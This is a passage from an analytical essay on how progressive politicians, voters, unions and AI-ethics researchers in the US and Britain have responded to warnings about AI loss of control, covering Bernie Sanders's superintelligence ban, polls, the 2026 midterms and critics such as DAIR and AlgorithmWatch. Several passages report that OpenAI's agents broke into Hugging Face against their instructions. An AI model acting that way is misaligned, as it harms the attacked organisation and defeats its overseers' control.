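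Sanders's critics objected more to his guests than to his warning. Fox News said he was "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a Washington Post editorial called cooperation with China a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tweeted that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard. But Xue had questioned whether the two countries were in a race and proposed that they develop safety standards together.

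By September 2026, loss of control had become a leading concern. In August, Sanders urged the heads of the AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", Common Dreams reported. The next month he introduced the superintelligence ban and scheduled a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for September 16. The scheduled speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

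| Date | Occasion | What Sanders put first | Where loss of control came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Interview | Workers' share of the gains | Late, as a dispute among experts |
| Late 2025 | Guardian article after the Hinton event | Control by billionaires, then jobs | The last question |
| End of April 2026 | Capitol panel | Spending and jobs | After elections, but with the most time |
| Late spring 2026 | Roundtable with Ro Khanna and Naomi Klein | Billionaires' motives and jobs | After jobs |
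| August and September 2026 | Letter to executives, bill, briefing | Loss of control | First |

The order depends partly on the occasion. Sanders went back to billionaires and jobs at the roundtable, only weeks after the April panel, and his June bill was about sharing the companies' wealth. He had heard a great deal from scientists by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much the incident changed his mind. His account of the cause hardly changed, since he blamed the greed of billionaires for the threat to wages in 2025 and for the threats to both wages and human survival in 2026. He had blamed corporations for decades before he met Hinton, so the anti-corporate framing gave him a way to explain the new danger but probably did not convince him that it was real.

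### Allies, and Democrats who keep quiet

Ro Khanna, a California congressman who may run for president in 2028, called a takeover by AI "a real risk" at the roundtable covered in Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI*. He said he did not know whether it would happen and asked why anyone would not take every precaution. This argument suits a politician who cannot judge the science, since it requires only that the danger be possible. But it does not settle how much to give up for safety, which is the difficult question when deciding on a ban or moratorium.

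Klein, who wrote *The Shock Doctrine*, focused on executives who want to be "free from their workers". She also described the Biden administration's attempts to prevent AI "from killing us all" as sensible policy. The reporter who covered the discussion was less persuaded, although the reporter's news site regularly publishes Sanders's warnings, and commented that fear of an AI apocalypse reflected human anxieties more than any impending threat and that autonomous weapons were the real and present danger.

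The progressives who ran for office on AI in 2026 mostly left extinction out of their campaigns. NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections* described several of them in the spring. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, talked about layoffs, data centers, children's safety and prices that algorithms adjust for each customer. Her primary opponent Abdul El-Sayed wanted data center developers to guarantee jobs and limit their use of water and energy. Graham Platner, the Senate candidate in Maine, promised to restrict surveillance. The Working Families Party, a small party on the left, called for a data center moratorium and a federal job for anyone displaced by AI. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, was the exception, and built his campaign for Congress around his work on AI safety legislation.

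Many other Democrats said little beyond complaining about energy costs, and in December 2025 House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to take a position on a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI. Representative Pramila Jayapal told NOTUS that many progressive members worried about money from AI companies, although their constituents were furious about data centers. Sanders estimated at the roundtable that the industry had already put $400 million into the 2026 elections. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative described a "chilling effect", because a candidate gains little by provoking the other side to spend $20 million.

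Majority support for regulating AI does not by itself give politicians a reason to campaign on it, and staying silent can be rational. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 65 percent of a district favors regulation, only 2 percent would change their vote over it, and speaking out would draw $20 million of hostile advertising. Speaking out would gain the candidate at most 2 points. The advertising, which could be about crime or taxes instead of AI, might lose the candidate more than that.

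### What unions have done

Unions have treated AI mainly as a matter of jobs, pay and control over work. The Writers Guild of America struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Sanders told Gizmodo that some unions were starting to negotiate for a share of productivity gains, and urged the union movement to be "militant". The AFL-CIO's AI agenda, announced in October 2025, focuses on bargaining rights, training and civil rights.

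The clearest sign of union interest in catastrophic AI risk is that the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers were on the program of the September 2026 assembly where Sanders and Casar spoke. Their place on the program does not commit either union to a ban on superintelligence, and both have reasons to hesitate. The AFL-CIO includes building unions whose members construct data centers, and the teachers' federation runs an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

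Unions also have a practical reason to doubt grand claims about AI. Sanders described employers who tell workers, "Take a cut or we replace you". Suppose a hospital asks 200 billing clerks to accept a 10 percent pay cut and threatens to replace them with software that can do only a third of their work. If their union has told them that AI will soon outperform every human being, it has made the threat sound more credible than it is. It has a better chance of protecting their pay if it can point to the software's mistakes. But the same doubt will hurt the clerks if the software improves before the next contract.

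Unions would be credible messengers if they warned about catastrophic AI risk. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, subtracted the percentage of British adults with an unfavorable view of each institution from the percentage with a favorable one. Trade unions scored +15 and AI companies −24.

### American polls by party

Distrust of AI companies is so widespread in the United States that it hardly distinguishes progressives from anyone else. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted for Demand Progress, which campaigns for stricter rules on the industry. Wilkins gives results from an Ipsos poll published by spring 2026.

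| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (Demand Progress) | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| Large technology companies "have too much influence over AI policy" (Demand Progress) | 81% | 81% | 74% |
| Government should make sure AI does not cause harm (Ipsos) | 67% | Not given | 63% |
| Government should make sure AI's answers are accurate (Ipsos) | 51% | Not given | 56% |

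Demand Progress has an interest in the answers, and respondents seldom defend a large company when a pollster asks whether it has "too much influence". The differences between the parties are more informative than the totals, because everyone heard the same wording. If each group made up about a third of the Demand Progress sample, the 10-point gap on trust is too large to be chance. The 4-point gap in the Ipsos poll may be due to chance.

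These polls are limited evidence about progressives because they group respondents by party, which puts socialists and moderate Democrats together. Their questions were also about companies and rules, not about whether AI might kill everyone, so the results don't distinguish voters who want regulation because a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice from those who fear extinction.

Democrats have not turned public unease about AI into confidence in their party. In an April 2026 poll by The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos that NOTUS cites, 51 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. In a Politico poll around the same time, 43 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. By November, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm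 Fight* (2026). Opinion probably soured over those months, which included the data center protests and the summer's hacks. The Politico and NBC figures do not measure how much, since the questions differed and the exit poll covered only people who voted.

### An experiment on why AI has not divided voters

Trade and immigration split voters into camps, and many people expected AI to do the same. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to find out why it had not. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, having registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing, or to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician:

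- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign.

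| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues found that optimistic and balanced politicians made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic politician, whose message was closest to what a progressive would say, did not make people less willing, but did not clearly make them more willing either. With groups of this size, chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest rise. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that making AI political reduces mobilization.

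Cautious Democrats usually say something close to the balanced statement. Jayapal, for instance, told NOTUS that AI "can be used for good" and that progressives want its benefits as well as protection from its risks. If the experiment is a guide, such a message persuades people that government should act but leaves them a little less willing to act themselves.

The statements also brought opinions closer together, since optimistic and pessimistic statements each mostly affected people who had leaned the other way. Of the roughly 3 percent who went on to sign a petition, 52 percent chose the balanced one, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Political ideology made no significant difference to people's reactions. Battiston and colleagues think this explains the parties' reluctance, since a party looks for issues that separate its supporters from its opponents,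 and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI.

Battiston and colleagues did not test a warning about extinction. The statements were about the economy, and the pessimistic one predicted job losses without accusing companies of risking people's lives. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found that the statements no longer had a measurable effect on policy preferences. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the fieldwork ended more than a year before the fight over data centers became national news.

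### Six attitudes in Britain

British progressives have several parties to choose from, which makes it easier to see where voters worried about AI go. Stone, who runs the research group Diffusion, analyzed a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults. Sixty-nine percent were more concerned than excited about AI's future. Eighty-five percent agreed that "we need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", while 10 percent preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly.

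Stone sorted people by how they felt about AI, whom they expected to benefit and whether they thought it was moving too fast.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% |
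| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% |

The Pragmatic Sceptics come closest to a progressive audience. They are mostly professionals, 40 percent of them intend to vote Green, and unions score +45 with them. The Alarmed Populists are almost as likely to choose the right-wing party Reform (25 percent) as the Greens (28 percent). Stone found that voters leaving Labour split by trust. Those who still believe the government could act go to the Greens, and the rest go to Reform. Voters who left Labour worried more about AI than those who stayed, but this does not show that AI drove them away, because people who distrust institutions in general would be likely both to worry about AI and to leave Labour.

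Stone advises presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires. When the alternative was encouraging business, 90 percent of Green voters, 62 percent of Labour voters and 55 percent of Reform voters chose to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while Conservatives split almost evenly. The question did not mention AI, so the result shows that the anti-corporate part of the message has a wide audience in Britain, but not that linking it to AI would change anyone's view of AI.

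Fifty-three percent of respondents were extremely or very concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons, and 52 percent that it might create biological ones. But they thought these outcomes less likely than losing their privacy or seeing low-paid jobs disappear. When asked which issues mattered most to them, they named the cost of living, immigration, the health service and jobs, and only a few percent named AI. Stone advises campaigners to connect AI with those concerns, for example by telling people that an algorithm raised their insurance premium. That would draw attention to AI as a cause of high prices, but it is unclear why it would draw attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

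### The elections of 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and many of the winners had attacked technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) named Gina Hinojosa, who became governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who defeated a Republican incumbent in Ohio. Both had appealed to voters' unease about data centers. Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics. Although he had sponsored the ban on superintelligence, he put lives last when he asked the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

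The victories are weak evidence that any message about AI won votes, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. If, for example, Democrats in general did 8 points better than in the previous election and those who attacked AI companies did 9 points better, the attacks might explain one point of the gain. They might explain none of it if those candidates were running where a data center had already raised electricity bills. Nobody has published that comparison, and Miller and colleagues credit "strong national headwinds" with carrying Democrats to victory. In Texas, Elon Musk also spent about $224 million on Republicans, so Hinojosa could run against him whatever she thought about AI.

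Primaries remove the effect of party, but they have their own complications. Bores lost his in June. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and receives money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million to defeat him. Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit. Miller and colleagues describe Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. His defeat therefore fits neither the claim that industry money decides such races nor the claim that voters reward candidates who warn about AI.

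Another problem is that McMorrow and El-Sayed both criticized the AI industry while competing for the same nomination, so at least one critic of the industry had to lose.

With two races still undecided, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed had won (59 percent), as had 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85 percent). Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado, whose state law aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems, and Scott Wiener of California, whose law covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

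Public First's success is awkward for an anti-corporate campaign. The group's money comes largely from people building AI. In the March primaries, one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Progressives who accept the warning about AI also have to decide whether to accept support from Anthropic's founders.

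Voters' own explanations connect the result more closely with AI. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent told NBC's exit pollsters that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, however, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those afraid of losing control of AI. Many voters had also just heard a lot about data centers, because campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about them, nearly all negative.

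Ballot measures come closer than candidate elections to testing voters' views, because voters decide the issue itself instead of choosing a candidate with positions on many issues. More than 30 measures restricting data centers passed. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes national limits, points out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The measures show local opposition to data centers, and voters in a few of the places that passed them may also have worried about what the AI systems inside would do.

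Sanders cited the local votes as a reason to ban new data centers nationwide. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also backed a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Senator Ed Markey promised to subpoena the companies. Investigations will probably come before legislation, because a law would still need Donald Trump's signature and he has opposed limits on AI.

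### Is AI overhyped?

Many people on the left who dislike AI companies do not believe the companies' claims about AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" in 2023. Others add that the industry is a bubble and that its products barely work, so nobody needs to fear them.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that this doubt has become the left's version of climate denial. He is criticizing his own side, since his best-known book, *Utopia for Realists*, argues for a basic income and a 15-hour work week. He agrees with the doubters about biased data, energy use and the flood of machine-made text. But he thinks they were wrong to expect progress to stop, and that they have changed their objection each time AI passed a test they had said it would fail. His examples include a gold medal at the International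 Mathematical Olympiad and METR's measurements, in which the length of coding task an AI can complete rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

The measurements are good evidence of rapid progress, but Bregman does not mention that METR counts a task as within a system's reach if the system succeeds half the time. An engineer who failed at half of her assignments would still need supervision. A reader who replied to him online made a similar point, agreeing that AI can be brilliant at finding errors but disagreeing that anyone should rely on it for durable software without an expert checking.

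Bregman's reply to claims that AI is a bubble is stronger. Opponents of AI often cite an MIT study in which 95 percent of corporate trials brought no measurable return. He says the 95 percent includes the 80 percent of companies that never tried AI, so 5 of every 20 companies that used it succeeded. He also cites Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. He writes that a bubble could still burst, but the chips and models would remain, as railways did after their investors lost money.

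The two sides disagree partly about whether AI understands anything, but the answer matters less to the danger than they tend to assume. At the Capitol panel, Zeng Yi called AI "only an information processing system" that does not know what people mean by love. He still thought it could cause a catastrophe, partly because people trust it as if it understood. A progressive could therefore agree with Chomsky that ChatGPT does not think and still worry about what such systems do when companies connect them to hospitals, banks and weapons.

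Bregman's evidence for a problem "of the left" is mainly about intellectuals and journalists, and voters look different, at least in Britain. More than four in five of Stone's Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI, and they scored well on a test of how it works, yet they are among the most worried. Bregman wants to shake skeptics and ask whether they have used the latest systems. But the three British groups that use AI most include both the most relaxed people in the country and some of the most anxious, so familiarity alone would not persuade everyone of his view.

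Bregman also disagrees with Sanders about what to do. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that the owners of AI will no longer need workers, taxpayers or voters, but he rejects a moratorium. If California stops data centers, he argues, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. Sanders's March bill tries to prevent both moves with a national freeze and an export ban. Bregman would have democracies build more data centers, staff public institutes that can test the most powerful models, negotiate treaties, and give every citizen a share in the wealth. Progressives in Europe, where American companies own most of the computing power, have a particular reason to prefer his plan, because a freeze would leave them dependent on the companies they want to restrain.

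## How AI-ethics researchers and advocates have responded

Unlike most of the left-wing doubters Rutger Bregman criticized, who write about AI only occasionally, AI ethics researchers study it for a living, and many of them blamed corporate profit for its harms years before Bernie Sanders did. In March 2023 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues to the letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. They attributed the race toward ever larger systems to "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" (DAIR, 2023). The anti-corporate framing of catastrophic risk rests on the same claim, but Gebru and her colleagues used it to argue against talk of catastrophe.

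They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call to mark synthetic images and text. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products produce. Like the letter's drafters, they did not want unelected technology executives to decide the future of AI, but they also objected to leaving the decision to the academics who had signed the letter, because many depended on money from Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering chatbot output, artists and gig workers.

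The reply raises several objections in one page, and other critics have developed them at greater length. Anti-corporate campaigners have much stronger answers to some of these objections than to others.

### Distraction from present harms

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply and was then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She objects that time, money and sympathy are limited, so whatever goes to a hypothetical disaster is lost to people AI is already hurting. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the same point about lawmakers' attention.

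A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) offers a milder version of the objection. It accepts that the alignment problem is unsolved and must be solved before anyone builds generally intelligent machines, but it recommends addressing more urgent harms first because such machines seemed remote and research money was short. In July 2025 it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its systems could now do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made these measurements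 itself, but if they are roughly right, the case for leaving alignment until later has weakened.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* offers another version, which concerns whose suffering counts. In this view, rich countries' warnings of extinction attract more investment to the digital economy, while people in poorer countries bear the harms. Kenya, for example, had misinformation wars before chatbots arrived.

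Anti-corporate campaigners can point out that they also talk about present harms and blame the same companies for them. This helps only if warnings about extinction leave enough attention for those harms.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the prose consistent across groups.

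Participants then rated possible effects of AI. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows how the ratings differed.

| Rating of AI's present harms | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
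|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 0.18 higher | Not asked in this form | 0.12 higher, possibly chance |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | 0.36 higher, possibly chance | 0.07 higher, possibly chance |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | 0.42 lower, borderline | 0.11 higher, possibly chance |

Nearly all the differences go the opposite way from what the distraction claim predicts. The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in the June study still thought present harms more likely.

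The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck alone, so they applied a stricter standard, which the fall narrowly missed. The June study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of just one, found no such fall. But it included no Britons, who made up half of the May sample, so it could not rule out a fall among them.

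A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, more cautiously counts the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review's reading is better, because the participants saw a few headlines once, and a rating scale lets people report more worry about everything at the same time.

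The experiments also did not compare warnings that blamed companies with warnings that did not, so they do not show whether blaming companies makes any difference. They do suggest that an anti-corporate campaigner can mention extinction without making the public care less about bias.

### Money, press coverage and lawmakers' time

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work the review cites, argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms from view. Their claim is about institutions. Public concern about one harm can grow without reducing concern about another, but budgets, front pages and committee calendars have limited room. For example, if a foundation spent $10 million a year on discrimination by automated systems, and its director moved $4 million of that to testing models for dangerous abilities after a year of news about extinction, groups that help tenants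 rejected by faulty software would lose 40 percent of their grants, even if a survey found the public just as worried about discrimination as before.

AlgorithmWatch is a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety. This is evidence that AI safety has a wealthy funder, but not that AI ethics lost funding, because Open Philanthropy has long cared about catastrophic risk and might never have spent the money on discrimination.

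Some well-known ethics groups were getting more money just as the risk of extinction from AI became news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but gave no timetable. Smaller, less well-known groups may have fared worse.

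Müller and Spielkamp looked at the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising in late August 2025 and found fewer openings for research on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. One day's advertisements are weak evidence, but the companies could have spent the money for these jobs on either kind of research.

There is less evidence on whether extinction warnings displaced other stories in the press. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright rose after the warnings of spring 2023, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. But searches measure curiosity rather than news coverage, and editors who put extinction on the front page may still have dropped stories about wrongful arrests.

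Governments have a mixed record. In November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects linked to existential risk. The organizers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labor unless those bodies have less influence. A House of Lords report later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

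Müller and Spielkamp see a direct channel of influence in the Senate. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead a series of forums on AI. But Bender and her podcast co-host, the sociologist Alex Hanna, counted one forum out of nine devoted to extinction (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*). They thought that was one too many, while Sanders complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the subject.

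According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. Bias and privacy should have gained ground if existential risk had been crowding them out, but they lost ground in Washington because Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The party in power evidently affects policy on present harms more than talk of extinction does. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, before Sanders made loss of control a leading concern, and it does not show how his campaign has since affected the Senate's calendar.

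### Rules written by the companies

In May 2023, technology executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on fast.ai, a machine-learning education site. They argued that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who signed were in the best position to do this. They also argued that the regulations these executives proposed against future rogue machines would strengthen their hold, letting them profit from AI while also being trusted to protect the public from it.

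Lazar and colleagues argued that the signatories faced a dilemma. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything to governments. If the danger depends on a breakthrough that nobody can foresee, other risks are more urgent. They also thought that a "rogue human" using AI could do any of the feared damage well before an AI could do it alone.

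An executive could escape the dilemma by replying that the danger may be five years away and that preparing will take that long. That answer was easy to dismiss in 2023 but is harder to dismiss after the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents involved were far from able to kill everyone.

Anti-corporate campaigners can accept most of this essay. They agree that the companies are the problem. Lazar and colleagues said that anyone who believed the warning should want to stop the most advanced work immediately, as Sanders does. The essay also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants godlike AI to exist. A bill that bans superintelligence until Congress decides otherwise puts that question to elected representatives.

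Müller and Spielkamp explain why an executive might prefer to discuss extinction. The warning doesn't threaten profits in the near term, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A ban with prison sentences would seriously hurt companies and their executives. The objection that industry would capture AI regulation therefore applies mainly to licensing.

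### The ideology behind the warnings

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these look forward to people merging with machines, or to digital minds spreading through space.

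Gebru and Torres trace the moral outlook behind the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, whose systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people escape accountability. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces the views of AI's most vocal enthusiasts and of those who predict catastrophe to the same beliefs.

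This objection is aimed mainly at longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose that 10 million billion people might one day live, and that a research project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. On a longtermist calculation, the project is worth 10 million lives, which makes a hospital that saves 10,000 look trivial. Müller and Spielkamp object that this arithmetic can override any present concern, including human rights, however speculative the probability.

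An anti-corporate campaigner can make the case without counting those future people. More than 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This answers the charge of longtermism, but not that of false precision. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from expert opinion, not from repeated trials as with a coin toss. The campaigner therefore has to argue that the danger is real enough to act on without claiming to know its size, as Ro Khanna did when he called for every precaution.

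A warning can be true even if the ideas behind it have eugenic ancestry, but that ancestry is a reason to ask what the people giving the warning want. Sanders has begun to ask this too. In a video described in Shorouk News' *السيناتور الأمريكي بيرني ساندرز* ("US Senator Bernie Sanders"), he attacked transhumanism by name, quoted Sam Altman's view that merging with machines may be the best outcome for people, and mocked Peter Thiel for hesitating when asked whether humanity should survive. He called such ideas absurd and irresponsible. Gebru and Torres would recognize much of the speech, though Sanders used it to support the warning about extinction that they distrust.

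Sanders has not addressed who funds the Future of Life Institute, which organized the September 2026 assembly where he spoke and whose co-founder, Max Tegmark, sat on his April panel. In its 2023 reply, DAIR described the institute as a longtermist organization whose vision includes space colonies and trillions of digital people. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was one of its major donors. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University who joined Bender and Hanna's podcast, also objected to effective altruists' money in congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Critics of extinction talk have donors too. Meta gives money to Brookings, which says that its donors do not influence its findings. The money does not prove either side wrong, but an anti-corporate movement will have trouble justifying money from AI fortunes.

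Gebru and Torres end their paper with advice that sounds much like AI safety. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety tests for those. A company can test a program that reads X-rays on thousands of X-rays, but nobody can list all the situations in which a machine meant to do everything might fail. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if they don't believe it will kill anyone.

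### Superintelligence as destiny

Müller and Spielkamp mainly object that both optimists and pessimists treat superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that people go from assuming it might arrive to assuming it will, which then limits every other choice. Governments ask how to make superintelligence share human values instead of asking what kinds of AI people want and who should build them. Citizens are left out of that discussion and can only hope that the engineers succeed.

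In 2023, DAIR objected to the pause letter's suggestion that society must "adapt" to the disruption AI would bring. It argued that people choose which machines to build and that regulation should shape companies' choices.

By proposing to ban superintelligence, Sanders implicitly agrees with both of them that it is not inevitable. A ban is a better answer than technical research on aligning superintelligence, which assumes that somebody will build it. However, Sanders's favorite image, a runaway train with no brakes, suggests that it is inevitable. Bender complained that he moves in one sentence from a possibility that frightens him to a train that is already under construction.

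AlgorithmWatch does not reject long-term risks. Müller and Spielkamp write that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to their existence. They consider this scenario, which closely resembles the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh described, as plausible as an AI that escapes control, and they complain that longtermists neglect it. They are also willing to borrow forecasting methods, as long as this does not mean neglecting justice and autonomy in favor of numbers.

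### Bender and Hanna on Sanders

Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which criticizes the industry's exaggerated claims. They call "AI" a marketing term and say enthusiasts and doomsayers promote the same belief in an all-powerful technology. Their podcast episode about Sanders's April panel, recorded on May 4, 2026, is the best direct evidence of how people with this view react when an anti-corporate politician warns about extinction.

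Hanna said it was "really disappointing" to see him go deeper into "the doomer space", and Maréchal called it a "descent into doomerism". She was especially sorry because he had long supported labor.

Sanders's attacks on companies made Bender and Maréchal more worried. Bender thought the doomers might have won him over by offering him a chance to "stick it to these big tech companies". She called this part of the argument insidious because it sounds like holding the companies accountable. Maréchal said that Sanders knows the technology industry is awful and sees effective altruists fighting its right wing, so he concludes that they are his friends. She thought too many people in Washington were making the same mistake.

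They mainly argued that the panel blamed machines for what people do. Maréchal compared the discussion with the debate about nuclear weapons, in which nobody thinks the bombs decide anything. David Krueger had said that the danger comes from autonomous agents, and Hanna replied that this view shifts accountability away from the officials and managers who choose to connect such systems to things that matter.

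The comparison with bombs worked better in May 2026 than it does now. Bombs do not act on their own, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company against their instructions. People can still be responsible when a machine does something they did not want, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites. The September bill partly meets the objection, because its penalties fall on companies and the people who run them.

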